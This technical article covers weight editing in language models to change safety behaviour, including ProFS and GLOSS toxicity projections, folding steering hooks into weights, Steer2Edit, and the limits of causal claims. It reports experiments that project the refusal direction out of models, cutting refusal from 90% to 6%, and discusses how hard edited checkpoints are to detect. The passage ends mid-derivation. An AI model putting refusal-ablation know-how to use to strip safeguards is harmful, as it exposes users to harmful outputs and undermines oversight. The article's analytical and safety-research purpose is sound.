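# Editing a model's weights to change its safety behaviour, and showing which parameters caused the change

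## Checkpoints, hooks and weight edits

Weight editing changes a language model's behaviour by replacing some of the numbers stored in it with newly computed values. The edited model gets no further training, and the software that runs it needs no extra code. Some edits correct a single fact, such as the name of the German chancellor. Safety edits aim to make a model less toxic, firmer in refusing harmful requests or less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the truth (sycophancy), or to repair safety behaviour that later training has damaged. Because an edit changes known parameters, it also seems to show where in the network a behaviour comes from, but confirming this is a separate and harder task than confirming that the edit works.

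### How heads and neurons add to the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. That vector, often several thousand numbers long, passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which is a small two-step network. Each block computes a new vector and adds it to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

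*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. That result stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

An attention block consists of several heads, which carry information between tokens. Each head takes a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, which gives a short vector r (often 64 or 128 numbers), and multiplies r by an output matrix to get a vector as long as the stream. Software usually stacks the heads' short vectors and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's vector by its own slice of the matrix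 and adding the results, so an editor can change one head's slice without changing the others.

The MLP block splits up in the same way. Its first matrix and a nonlinear function produce one number per neuron. Its second matrix has one column per neuron, and the block's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's number. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) adopts an earlier comparison with a key-value store, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the input and the second holds the content that each detected pattern contributes. The paper's method, ProFS, removes toxic directions from the second matrix.

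*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats each attention head's slice of the attention output matrix and each neuron's column in the second MLP matrix as an editable component. Both write directly to the residual stream, so their outputs are in the same space as any direction found there.

The matrices are the model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the vectors that the network computes afresh each time it runs. A checkpoint is the saved file of the weights, and it counts as a standard checkpoint if ordinary software can run it with no added code and no change of architecture. There are three ways to change what such a model does:

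- Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples. An algorithm measures the model's error, works out how each weight contributed to it and shifts the weights slightly, often over a thousand or more steps.
- A hook is code that changes activations at some chosen point while the model runs. The file stays as it was.
- A weight edit computes a change to the stored weights directly, usually from a formula, and saves the result as a new checkpoint.

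### Why a linear hook equals an edit

Many hooks use a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with some behaviour. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the activations on examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that do not. To suppress the behaviour, the hook removes the component of an activation along this direction.

In a toy stream with two dimensions, the vector v = (0.6, 0.8) represents a toxicity direction. Its length is 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A component has the matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). For the input h = (1, 1), its output Wh is (2, 1).

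A hook on the output (2, 1) first computes its component along v = (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. It then subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6), leaving (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along v, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

In matrix form the hook multiplies the output by I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Here I − vvᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). An editor can do that multiplication once, in advance, on W itself. The edited matrix has the rows (1.28, −0.48) and (−0.96, 0.36), and applied to h = (1, 1) it gives (0.8, −0.6) again. The two agree for every input, because the order in which one groups a chain of matrix products does not matter:

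(I − vvᵀ)(Wh) = ((I − vvᵀ)W)h

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give the same derivation for full-sized models. The edit is a rank-one update, meaning it moves the output only along v, by an amount that depends on how far the input points along the fixed direction Wᵀv, which is (1.2, 0.8) in the example. Multiplying vvᵀ by a factor a between 0 and 1 makes the removal partial. With a = 0.5, the output becomes (1.4, 0.2). Making a negative amplifies the behaviour, but only where the output already has some component along v, so, as Glass and colleagues point out, it cannot induce a feature that was absent.

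The equality also holds for some hooks other than projections. Zhu and Khalili (2026) state the general rule in *WAQS* that a hook folds exactly into a neighbouring matrix if and only if it is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector c. If the layer computes Wh + b, the new weight is MW and the new bias is Mb + c.

A weight edit can still respond to the input. Zhu and Khalili train a small classifier that scores an activation x for a concept with a quadratic formula, f(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b, and then push x in the direction that raises the score fastest. That direction, 2Ax + w, varies with the activation but is affine in x, so the intervention can be folded into the weights. They prove that among smooth scores, only polynomials of degree two or less have this property. Letting the direction vary seems to matter in practice. On truthfulness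 questions put to Llama-2-7B, holding the direction at its average lowered a combined score for truth and informativeness from 20.4 to 13.5.

### Where the equality stops

The derivation covers the output of one matrix, but the stream is the sum of many outputs. Suppose the stream already carries (1, 1) when the edited matrix adds its output, (0.8, −0.6). The total is (1.8, 0.4), whose component along the toxicity direction v is 1.4, the same as before the addition. The edit stops this matrix from contributing along v but doesn't remove what the rest of the model contributes. A hook applied to the stream after the addition would have reduced the component along v to zero.

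To match such a hook at every layer, an editor has to treat every matrix that feeds the stream. Glass and colleagues list them: typically the token embedding, and in each layer the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix. This works for full removal because projecting each term of a sum gives the same result as projecting the sum. (If the layers have bias vectors, those need the same treatment.)

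A weight edit cannot reproduce every change a hook can make to the residual stream. As Zhu and Khalili acknowledge, a hook that transforms the stream at only one layer must also transform what earlier layers have added, which reaches that layer along a path with no weight matrix to edit. The two methods also give different results when they only partly remove the component along v. A hook that halves this component at each of thirty layers halves the embedding's contribution thirty times, whereas the weight edit halves every contribution once.

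Some architectures normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, whereas many normalise only the block's input. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) notes that Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 both use this extra step, called post-LayerNorm. It rescales the vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rescaling alone doesn't restore a component along v that an edit has removed, but the gains can. With gains of 1 and 2, the cleaned output (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along v. On such a model, an edit before the normalisation and a hook after it are therefore different interventions, and a recipe derived on Llama may not carry over.

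Another common form of steering adds a constant vector. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights, but the formula from Zhu and Khalili can absorb one because it includes a bias term b. The bias is needed because a matrix alone maps the zero vector to the zero vector, so it cannot add the same vector to every output. Many models have no bias terms. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama and Gemma among those that drop them, which helps keep training stable, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 excludes them all. In these models the constant has no existing parameter to go into. An editor can add a bias to the file, but the result is a standard checkpoint only if the serving software accepts a bias at that spot. Elhage and colleagues mention a mathematical workaround that uses a dimension of the stream that always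 equals one, but an editor could use it only if the model already had such a dimension or something close to it.

Some hooks act only under a certain condition. In the running example of *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), the code compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector and, if the similarity exceeds a threshold, adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. No fixed matrix can reproduce a switch like this. Suppose the hook in the toy model removes the component along v only when that component is greater than 1. The output (2, 1) has a component of 2, so it becomes (0.8, −0.6). Half that output, (1, 0.5), has a component of exactly 1, so it stays as it is. A linear map would have to send it to half of (0.8, −0.6), which is (0.4, −0.3). The effect of a rank-one edit is proportional to the input's component along the chosen direction, so it is zero only when that component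 is zero.

The link between weight changes and activation changes is looser still for weight changes in general, such as those that fine-tuning makes throughout a network. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives only a local, first-order equivalence between the two, and says it may fail when the changes are large.

### The case for a file and the case for a hook

The oldest argument for editing weights is speed. Folding a projection into a matrix adds no computation at run time, since the matrix stays the same size. Hooks used to slow models down a great deal. To run fast, serving software records the whole sequence of operations on the graphics processor once, as a CUDA graph, and replays it for each token without involving the main processor. An ordinary Python hook breaks the recording, so the main processor must launch every operation one by one. Blum, Silberstein and David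 measured the slowdown on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering a single layer increased the average time per token by 154% in the research tool NNsight and by 443% in TransformerLens.

But in the same experiment, the slowdown was only 1.2% when Blum and colleagues built the steering code into the recorded graph. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, still gives no access to a model's internal states. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a plug-in that adds this access and keeps the recorded graphs by default. They report that steering with it adds a small overhead. For a company that runs its own servers, speed is no longer much of a reason to prefer an edit.

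Compatibility is a better reason to edit weights instead of using hooks. Sun and colleagues stress that optimised inference and training systems are built for a fixed forward pass (the sequence of computations from input to output), which an edit leaves unchanged. They concede that more engineering could in principle make hooks work with these systems too. Zhu and Khalili add that edited models also keep working with compression tools and distribution formats. Compatibility matters most when a developer publishes a model for download, because the developer can't control which program people run it in. Anyone who loads the edited file gets the edit. A hook is stored in separate code or settings, so the weights run without it if someone copies only the weights file or forgets to turn the hook on.

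People can also fine-tune an edited checkpoint like any other, but the edited behaviour may not survive. Glass and colleagues edited five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to remove the refusal direction, which cut the average share of harmful prompts that the models refused from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the edited models on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The refusal rate rose back to 61%, even though later training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of their runs. The update disturbed the edited direction 2.9 times as much as it disturbed random directions on average, but mostly in ways that did not restore the old weights. The same training raised the refusal rate of unedited models only from 90% to 94%, so it did not simply produce refusals everywhere. Reinforcement learning against a reward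 model on another dataset left the edited models' refusal rate at 7%.

These edits removed a safety behaviour, so the percentages may not carry over to edits that add one. I think a modest practical lesson does carry over. Finding the edit intact in the weights is no evidence that the behaviour is intact, so developers have to test the behaviour again after each round of training.

 Glass and colleagues themselves prefer hooks wherever they are available, because a developer can recompute the steering vector after fine-tuning.

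An operator can also switch a hook off to restore the original model. In the system that Blum and colleagues built, this takes microseconds, compared with 28 seconds to restart the server for an 8-billion-parameter model. Their system also lets two users whose requests share a batch have different hooks active, and the plug-in from Ko and colleagues accepts a different steering strength for each request. With a hook, a researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights with the intervention on and off, whereas the same comparison for a weight edit requires two checkpoints. The original weights cannot always be recovered from the edited file alone. A full projection erases the part of W that pointed along v, and restoring it requires a copy of the old weights or of the difference.

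An edited checkpoint's matrices have the same names and sizes as those of the model it came from, and ordinary software treats the two models alike. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how a model has been modified since release as one of the questions that forensic methods need to answer. Documentation often does not help. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, but its field for naming a parent model is optional and nobody verifies it (Bin Adil and Aamir, *modelDNA*, 2026). *modelDNA* cites an earlier count that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models.

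An analyst can find evidence of an edit in the weights themselves. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of weights with a database of known models, and it picked the right parent for all 13 derived models in their benchmark. This identifies the ancestor but not the purpose of an edit. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied rank-one edits that insert a false fact. From the edited weights alone, they could often identify the inserted answer, with up to 99% accuracy. They also restored the original answer by deleting the edited matrix's strongest components, which worked in up to 94% of cases on the old model GPT2-XL but only about 63% on Qwen2.5. This reversal relies on the edit having added a prominent component, whereas a projection removes one. After a projection, the edited matrix produces no output along v apart from rounding error,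 which is unusual enough that an analyst could search for it.

### Two meanings of "without fine-tuning"

Papers on weight editing often describe their methods as training-free or tuning-free, which is strictly speaking true. Sun and colleagues sort the model's answers by whether they show the behaviour, average the activations in each group and put the averages into a formula. Uppaal and colleagues also use no gradient-based training. These methods still need a set of example texts and some ordinary runs of the model.

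In the looser sense, researchers train other models to compute the edit but don't train the deployed model itself. They might fine-tune one copy to behave well and another to behave badly, subtract one set of weights from the other, and apply the difference to the deployed model. The edit still requires training data and computing power, and it can also transfer other things the auxiliary models learned in training.

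Some methods fall in between. Zhu and Khalili train a classifier on activations. The classifier is far smaller than a language model, but it learns from labelled data. Glass and colleagues used an automated search to find the best strength at each layer for some of their edits. This involves no training, only repeated trial and error on the model.

### What a successful edit is evidence for

If editing one attention head makes a model less toxic, people tend to confuse three claims that each need their own evidence: that the edit reduced the toxicity, that the head normally produces toxic output, and that the head does nothing else.

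To show that an edit changed the behaviour, a researcher compares the model before and after on the same prompts and adds a random control, an intervention of the same size on randomly chosen components or directions. Without the control, a drop in the behaviour might come from general damage to the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example that uses a hook instead of a weight edit. In one set of 50 test runs, a model showed an unwanted response pattern, "derailing", 21 times. Removing the direction that the researchers had linked to derailing reduced the count to 9, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 19. They removed the linked direction at all 80 layers because later layers would otherwise have written it back. The direction therefore accounts for most but not all of the derailing in that set.

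A successful edit does not show that the head produces the behaviour in the unedited model. An editor could take a head with no connection to toxicity and give it a large new output pointing away from v. Toxicity might well fall, even though the head's original weights had no part in causing it. Researchers look for evidence of a component's normal role using ablation and activation patching. Ablation deletes or neutralises the component to see what changes. Activation patching replaces the component's activation with its activation from another prompt or another model, and measures the effect on the output.

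Patching changes a model's activations during one run and leaves its weights intact, while a weight edit changes the function the model computes on every run (*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, 2026). A head that matters on the fifty prompts in a patching experiment may do something quite different on the millions of prompts an edited checkpoint will process.

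Even a clean ablation measures both the component's own contribution and the response of later layers to the edit. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) points out that when an editor projects a direction out of one head's output matrix, the change in what that head adds to the residual stream can be calculated exactly, but it is an assumption that all the other components behave as before. Later layers read the altered stream and may compensate for the missing piece or amplify the effect of removing it.

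The claim that the head does nothing else is the hardest to support, because it covers every input the model could receive. Researchers usually test utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks such as general knowledge and arithmetic. For refusal edits, they should also test over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. Good scores rule out broad damage, but the head may still matter for a task that no benchmark covers. The model's structure gives reason to expect shared roles, because many neurons contribute to the same dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. An edit along one direction can therefore easily disturb something besides its target.

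## Removing a toxicity subspace from the weights

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) was an early attempt to replace preference training with a computed edit. Uppaal and colleagues, who developed it, compare it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Over many small steps, DPO changes the weights to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the original model.

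ProFS uses the same kind of pairs without any training. It finds a few directions in the residual stream that separate toxic from non-toxic text, then stops the upper MLP blocks from writing along them. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), this reduced toxicity more than DPO did. GPT-2 was released in 2019 and Mistral 7B, the newest base model in the paper, in 2023, so later tests on newer models matter a good deal.

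### From sentence pairs to a projection

The data are pairs of short English passages. The non-toxic passage comes from a collection based on Wikipedia, and a language model steered towards abuse wrote the toxic counterpart, which opens with the same words. For each layer it edits, ProFS does the following:

1. Run both passages of every pair through the model and record one vector for each passage at that layer. Stack the toxic vectors as the rows of a matrix X⁺ and the non-toxic ones as the rows of X⁻.
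2. Subtract, which gives T⁰ = X⁺ − X⁻.
3. Average the rows of X⁻ to get the corpus mean μ, and remove the component along μ from every row of T⁰. The result is T = T⁰(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²). This step is called centring.
4. Apply singular value decomposition to T and keep the first k right singular vectors, v₁ to vₖ.
5. Project these directions out of the second MLP matrix W, which the paper calls the MLP-value matrix: W becomes (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − … − vₖvₖᵀ)W.

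Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix into a product UΣVᵀ. The columns of V, called the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors. The first, v₁, is the direction along which the projections of the matrix's rows have the greatest total squared length. The second has the greatest total among directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, are the square roots of these totals. Since the rows of T are differences between partners, its v₁ is the direction in which toxic and non-toxic partners differ most.

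To see why the third step is there, suppose the stream has only three dimensions, where the first encodes common words, the second toxicity and the third the topic.

| | Non-toxic | Toxic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (10, 0, 3) | (19, 4, 3) | (9, 4, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (12, 0, −3) | (4, 5, −3) | (−8, 5, 0) |

Subtraction cancels the topic. The mean of the non-toxic vectors is (11, 0, 0), so centring clears the first axis and leaves (0, 4, 0) and (0, 5, 0). The first singular vector is therefore (0, 1, 0), the toxicity axis. Without centring, it would be roughly (1, −0.04, 0), because these pairs differ most in their use of common words. Projecting out that direction would damage the model's grammar and leave its toxicity almost unchanged.

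Uppaal and colleagues justify the procedure with a factor model, which splits each passage's vector into parts:

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + B̃f̃ + u⁺

x⁻ = a⁻μ + B̃f̃ + u⁻

The columns of B are the toxic directions, and the columns of B̃ are the directions that encode context. The vectors f and f̃ give the amount of each in a particular pair, a⁺ and a⁻ are numbers, and u⁺ and u⁻ are noise. Subtraction cancels the shared context and centring removes the μ terms, leaving the toxic part plus noise. The error in the recovered subspace is at most a constant times the size of the noise divided by the kth singular value of the toxic signal. The estimate improves with more pairs because the signal grows faster than the noise.

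To see what a direction encodes, one can compare it with the model's output vector for every token and list the best matches. At layer 14 of GPT-2, μ matched commas and words like "the". The first two singular vectors matched swear words and insults, while the third and fourth matched words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization". This fits the assumed model of the paired passages, except that the third and fourth directions should have been weaker if the passages in each pair really shared their context. In one pair, for example, the non-toxic passage is about an advertisement with Donald Trump Jr. and the toxic one is about an advertisement with Snoop Dogg. Uppaal and colleagues removed only the first two directions (k = 2) for GPT-2, which leaves the context directions in place. For the larger models they chose k = 10 by cross-validation, and some of those ten directions may well encode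 topics.

### Results against DPO

To measure toxicity, Uppaal and colleagues gave each model about 1,200 prompts known to provoke abuse and scored the continuations with a classifier called Detoxify. They also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better), and, for the larger models, the average score on seven standard tasks. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000. Each cell below gives results for the original model, then DPO, then ProFS.

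| Model | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.00 / 36.36 / 26.83 | 29.70 / 29.86 / 32.50 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45 / 36.42 / 30.40 | 7.49 / 7.52 / 7.99 | 64.23 / 65.32 / 63.59 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45 / 23.96 / 26.03 | 8.22 / 8.38 / 8.83 | 63.59 / 63.66 / 63.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47 / 45.31 / 43.49 | 14.67 / 14.37 / 13.83 | 51.57 / 51.55 / 51.80 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.31 / 43.67 / 37.36 | 13.24 / 13.96 / 14.53 | 51.92 / 52.46 / 52.48 |

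ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO on four models and less on Mistral-SFT, the only one of the five already trained to follow instructions. The gain on OPT was only three points. DPO used default settings and barely changed the toxicity of OPT or GPT-J, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The edit reduced utility only slightly on average, but some individual results changed more. On Mistral 7B, the score for WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, fell from 73.95 to 70.96, with a standard error of about 1.3. Perplexity rose on every model except OPT.

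ProFS needs little data. On GPT-2, it reduced toxicity to 30.64 with 50 pairs, and increasing the number of pairs from 500 to 1,000 made almost no difference. DPO barely changed the score with 100 pairs and reached 37.61 with 500. ProFS took 16 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 187 seconds for DPO.

A Mistral model edited on the toxicity pairs could still explain the origin of a swear word and write about why slurs hurt people. These are single examples, but they suggest that the edit makes the model less likely to use such words unprompted but still able to discuss them.

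### Why flipped labels hardly matter

People disagree about what counts as toxic, so preference data contain mistakes. Uppaal and colleagues simulated these mistakes by swapping the labels in a growing share of the pairs. With half of the pairs swapped, DPO raised GPT-2's toxicity above its starting level, to 51.40%, while ProFS still reduced it to 28.15%.

The right singular vectors of T are the eigenvectors of TᵀT, which is the sum of ttᵀ over all rows t. Swapping a pair turns t into −t, but (−t)(−t)ᵀ = ttᵀ, so the sum and its eigenvectors stay the same.

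However, the proof treats μ as fixed, while the algorithm computes it from the passages labelled non-toxic, so a swap puts a toxic passage into the average. In the toy example, swapping the second pair moves μ from (11, 0, 0) to (7, 2.5, 0), about 20 degrees towards the toxicity axis. Centring then leaves part of the toxicity out of the edit. The projection removes only 89% of a component along the toxicity axis, and it also removes 11% of a component along the common-word axis.

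The invariance is approximate. The approximation is close on GPT-2 because the toxic and non-toxic means point in almost exactly the same direction at every layer, which makes the tilt very small. The rise from 26.83 to 28.15 is also within the spread between runs (standard deviations of 0.89 and 1.48). An editor who wanted exact invariance could discard the first singular vector of T⁰ instead of μ, because swapping labels cannot affect that vector. Uppaal and colleagues report that μ and the first singular vector are numerically the same.

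ProFS tolerates swapped labels because it hardly uses the labels. It removes whatever most distinguishes the two passages in each pair, whichever one is toxic. If all the toxic passages were also slangy and all the others encyclopaedic, it would remove that difference too. The algebra that lets it tolerate swapped labels doesn't help with pairs in which neither passage is toxic, because those contribute rows with no toxic signal. Some pairs in the dataset are like this, as the paper acknowledges, and the edit worked anyway.

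### What the overlap with DPO shows

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. To derive this they replace the language model with a single matrix W, followed by the usual conversion of scores into probabilities. The first DPO gradient, the direction in which training initially changes the weights, is then

−(β/N) Σ (w⁺(x⁺)ᵀ − w⁻(x⁻)ᵀ)

where N is the number of pairs, β is a constant, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the output vectors of the tokens that follow the toxic and the non-toxic text. By the factor model, x⁺ contains the toxic directions mixed with the mean, the context and noise. DPO has to average the noise away over many pairs, whereas SVD extracts the directions at once.

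The derivation of ProFS relies on an assumption it doesn't prove. In the gradient, x is on the right, so the toxic directions describe which inputs W responds to. But ProFS multiplies W from the left, which changes what W can output. The derivation supports this edit only if the output vectors of toxic tokens lie in the subspace spanned by the toxic directions. The lists of matching tokens suggest that they partly do.

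The paper also measures how much of the first DPO gradient lies in the toxic subspace on GPT-2. For each layer's second MLP matrix, it computes ‖PG‖/‖G‖, where G is the gradient and P is the projection onto the subspace. A random matrix should give about √(2/1024), or 0.04, because the subspace has 2 of the residual stream's 1,024 dimensions. The real gradients gave considerably higher ratios, especially in later layers and when computed from more preference pairs. But the chart's axis ends at about 0.45, and a ratio that high would still put only about a fifth of the gradient's squared length in the subspace.

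This is decent evidence that DPO starts by pushing partly along the directions that ProFS removes, but weak evidence that those directions produce the toxicity. Both calculations start from the same kind of pairs, so some overlap is built in. A random matrix is also an easy baseline to beat, because real gradients tend to concentrate in a few directions whatever the task. The gradient from an unrelated set of preferences would have been a harder test. The measurement also covers only the first step of DPO, while *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) reports that a full run shifts activations across all the MLP neurons.

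### The centring test

In the paper's most instructive experiment, Uppaal and colleagues edited GPT-2 again with the same number of pairs but skipped the centring step, and the method went wrong.

| Edit | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| ProFS with centring | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| ProFS without centring | 9.91 | 94.89 |

The second edit gave a much better toxicity score, but the model could no longer write coherently. Given the word "Bloody", it added "Sunday" and then a string of quotation marks, commas and the code "c0" over and over. The toxicity score misses this failure because a classifier trained to spot abuse does not flag such text.

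Without centring, the first singular vector is the corpus mean. If k stayed at 2, the uncentred edit removed the mean and only one toxic direction, while the centred edit removed two toxic directions. The uncentred edit therefore removed less of the toxic subspace but lowered the toxicity score by 17 points more, so most of that extra fall must come from the loss of ordinary language. Uppaal and colleagues later wrote that effective editing requires "the purest possible toxic subspace". A toxicity score can fall because an edit removed the source of toxicity or because it broke the model, so a lower score alone does not show that the edited parameters caused the toxicity.

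Damaging the model can also raise its toxicity score. Applying the same projection to layers 1 to 10 of GPT-2 raised toxicity to 74.63% and perplexity to 38.41. Editing all 24 layers left toxicity at 49.80%, slightly above the unedited model, even though editing only layers 15 to 24 gave the best result. If toxicity were simply stored along these directions, removing them from every layer should have worked at least as well.

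Perplexity exposed the failure here because the damage was so severe. It measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, so it can miss milder faults in what the model itself writes. Language-model judges can miss them too. In a separate test on general preferences, GPT-4o mini rated the edited Mistral's answers above the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. One of the winning answers, to a request for help with a phishing site, consists of ever "longer" versions of the same sentence and includes a statement that the user will probably succeed. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), which tests other editing methods, pairs its safety classifier with a detector for degenerate text, a combination that seems a sensible minimum.

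### Newer models and a random control

Few outside groups have tested ProFS. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 papers and found that ProFS was the only method that edits parameters. They left it out of their experiments because they considered toxicity filtering outside their focus. *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025), which promotes a competing method, confirms that ProFS reduces toxicity.

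The fullest test on newer models also comes from competitors. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares ProFS with DPO and with GLOSS, the paper's own successor to ProFS. It uses the same classifier and scores the first ten tokens of each continuation. Each cell gives toxicity in per cent, with a fluency score in brackets that falls when a model repeats itself.

| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
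|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.1 (5.22) | 36.8 (5.15) | 27.7 (4.30) | 26.2 (4.89) |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 (5.41) | 39.2 (5.41) | 31.7 (5.25) | 25.3 (5.35) |
| Qwen3-14B | 46.9 (5.59) | 29.2 (5.35) | 22.7 (4.72) | 21.4 (5.42) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7 (5.44) | 27.5 (5.28) | 29.6 (4.24) | 24.5 (5.17) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4 (5.40) | 29.1 (5.21) | 23.1 (4.22) | 22.8 (4.94) |

(They also list GPT-J, but the ProFS figures match those in the original paper and may not come from a new run.)

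The main result carries over, as ProFS reduced toxicity on all five models and did so by more than DPO on four. It also made all five more repetitive than DPO did. On Llama 3.1, perplexity rose only from 9.71 to 11.59 while fluency fell by more than a fifth. Perplexity tends to understate this kind of fault. The centring test gives reason to suspect that some of the toxicity reduction on these models comes from duller text.

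Duan and colleagues blame ProFS for computing a separate subspace for each layer. When they looked up the tokens that match each layer's first direction, they found mostly swear words in the middle layers but not in the earliest or latest ones. The last two layers of GPT-2 gave single letters and words like "and" and "the". ProFS edits those layers, so it may be removing ordinary language there despite the centring. Uppaal and colleagues had reported that toxicity looks similar across layers, but their token lists come from layers 14 and 16.

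GLOSS pools the candidate directions from all layers and ranks them by how many of their matching tokens appear on a list of bad words. It keeps the high-scoring directions, condenses them into one shared subspace of 5 to 14 dimensions, and projects that subspace out of the second MLP matrix in every edited layer. Skipping the ranking made both toxicity and perplexity worse on every model. The word list biases the method towards profanity, and a classifier trained on abusive comments probably reacts to the same words, so the results are better evidence about swearing than about contempt in polite language. Repetition also remains a problem. One output that the paper presents as a success, with a toxicity score of 0.012, repeats "I'm not interested in your business" until it reaches the length limit.

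Duan and colleagues also ran the random control needed for the centring test, projecting out random subspaces of the same size as the toxic one and at right angles to it. Toxicity stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the original on all six models, including GPT-J, while perplexity rose more than it did under GLOSS. General damage of that size evidently does not lower the toxicity score, so most of the reduction under GLOSS must come from the particular directions it removes. However, perplexity on Qwen3-8B rose from 10.60 to 13.83, which is odd because the random subspace covers 8 of 4,096 dimensions and should hold only about 0.2% of a matrix's output. The control would be more convincing with an explanation for that rise.

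Other researchers have applied the method beyond toxicity. *Nullu* (2024) uses the same SVD and projection on vision-language models that describe objects that aren't in the picture, and repeats the argument about DPO. *VCE* (2026) also projects a hallucination subspace out of the weights and reports small gains, such as a rise from 79.18% to 79.67% in LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at judging whether an object is present. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) argues that one fixed projection doesn't suit every image. It stores several subspaces, combines them for each input and applies the result to the activations instead of editing the weights.

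ProFS and GLOSS both edit the second MLP matrix of an upper layer as a single block. The random control links toxicity to a few directions in the residual stream. But the edit removes every neuron's output along those directions in the edited layers, so the experiment cannot show which neurons were writing to them.

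## Turning steering vectors into edits of single components

Steer2Edit, by Sun and colleagues, uses steering vectors to score every attention head and MLP neuron. It leaves those with low scores unchanged and edits each of the others by its own amount. The output is a standard checkpoint. Sun and colleagues claim that this reduces utility less than steering with hooks does, and that the pattern of edits shows which components govern a behaviour.

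### Deriving the update

For safety, the steering vectors are the usual differences between averages, here over two sets of responses that the model itself wrote: refusals of harmful requests, minus helpful answers to harmless ones. Each layer has two vectors, one for the attention block's output and one for the MLP block's. Every head or neuron uses the vector v of its own block. (The two sets differ in topic as well as in refusal, so v may partly encode how harmful the request is.)

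The edit adds a rank-one update ΔW = λukᵀ to the component's matrix W. The vector u sets the direction of the output shift, k determines which inputs trigger it, and λ sets its strength.

The output direction u follows from requiring the edit to change the output only along v. For any vector z perpendicular to v, zᵀΔWh = λ(zᵀu)(kᵀh) must be zero for every input. Since kᵀh is nonzero for some inputs, zᵀu must be zero for every such z, so u must lie along v. Sun and colleagues use the unit vector v̂ = v/‖v‖.

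The input direction k is meant to make the edit act most on inputs where the component already writes strongly along v. For an input h, the existing output's alignment with v is vᵀWh = (Wᵀv)ᵀh, and the edit's shift is proportional to kᵀh. If k is parallel to Wᵀv, these two quantities have a correlation of 1 or −1 across inputs, the strongest possible.

The strength depends on the component's average behaviour. With μ as its mean input, the score is

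g = cos(v, Wμ)

which is 1 if the average output points along v, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. Sun and colleagues choose the strengths of all components to maximise the sum of

gλ − ρ(α|λ| + (1 − α)λ²/2)

where the first term rewards edits that agree with the scores. The penalty on |λ| makes weak edits not worth having, and the penalty on λ² restrains strong ones. The number ρ sets the overall penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two terms. For positive λ, the slope g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ is zero at λ = (g − ρα)/(ρ(1 − α)), provided that g exceeds ρα. The negative case mirrors this, so the full rule is

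λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Statisticians call it soft-thresholding. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, both ρα and ρ(1 − α) are 0.2:

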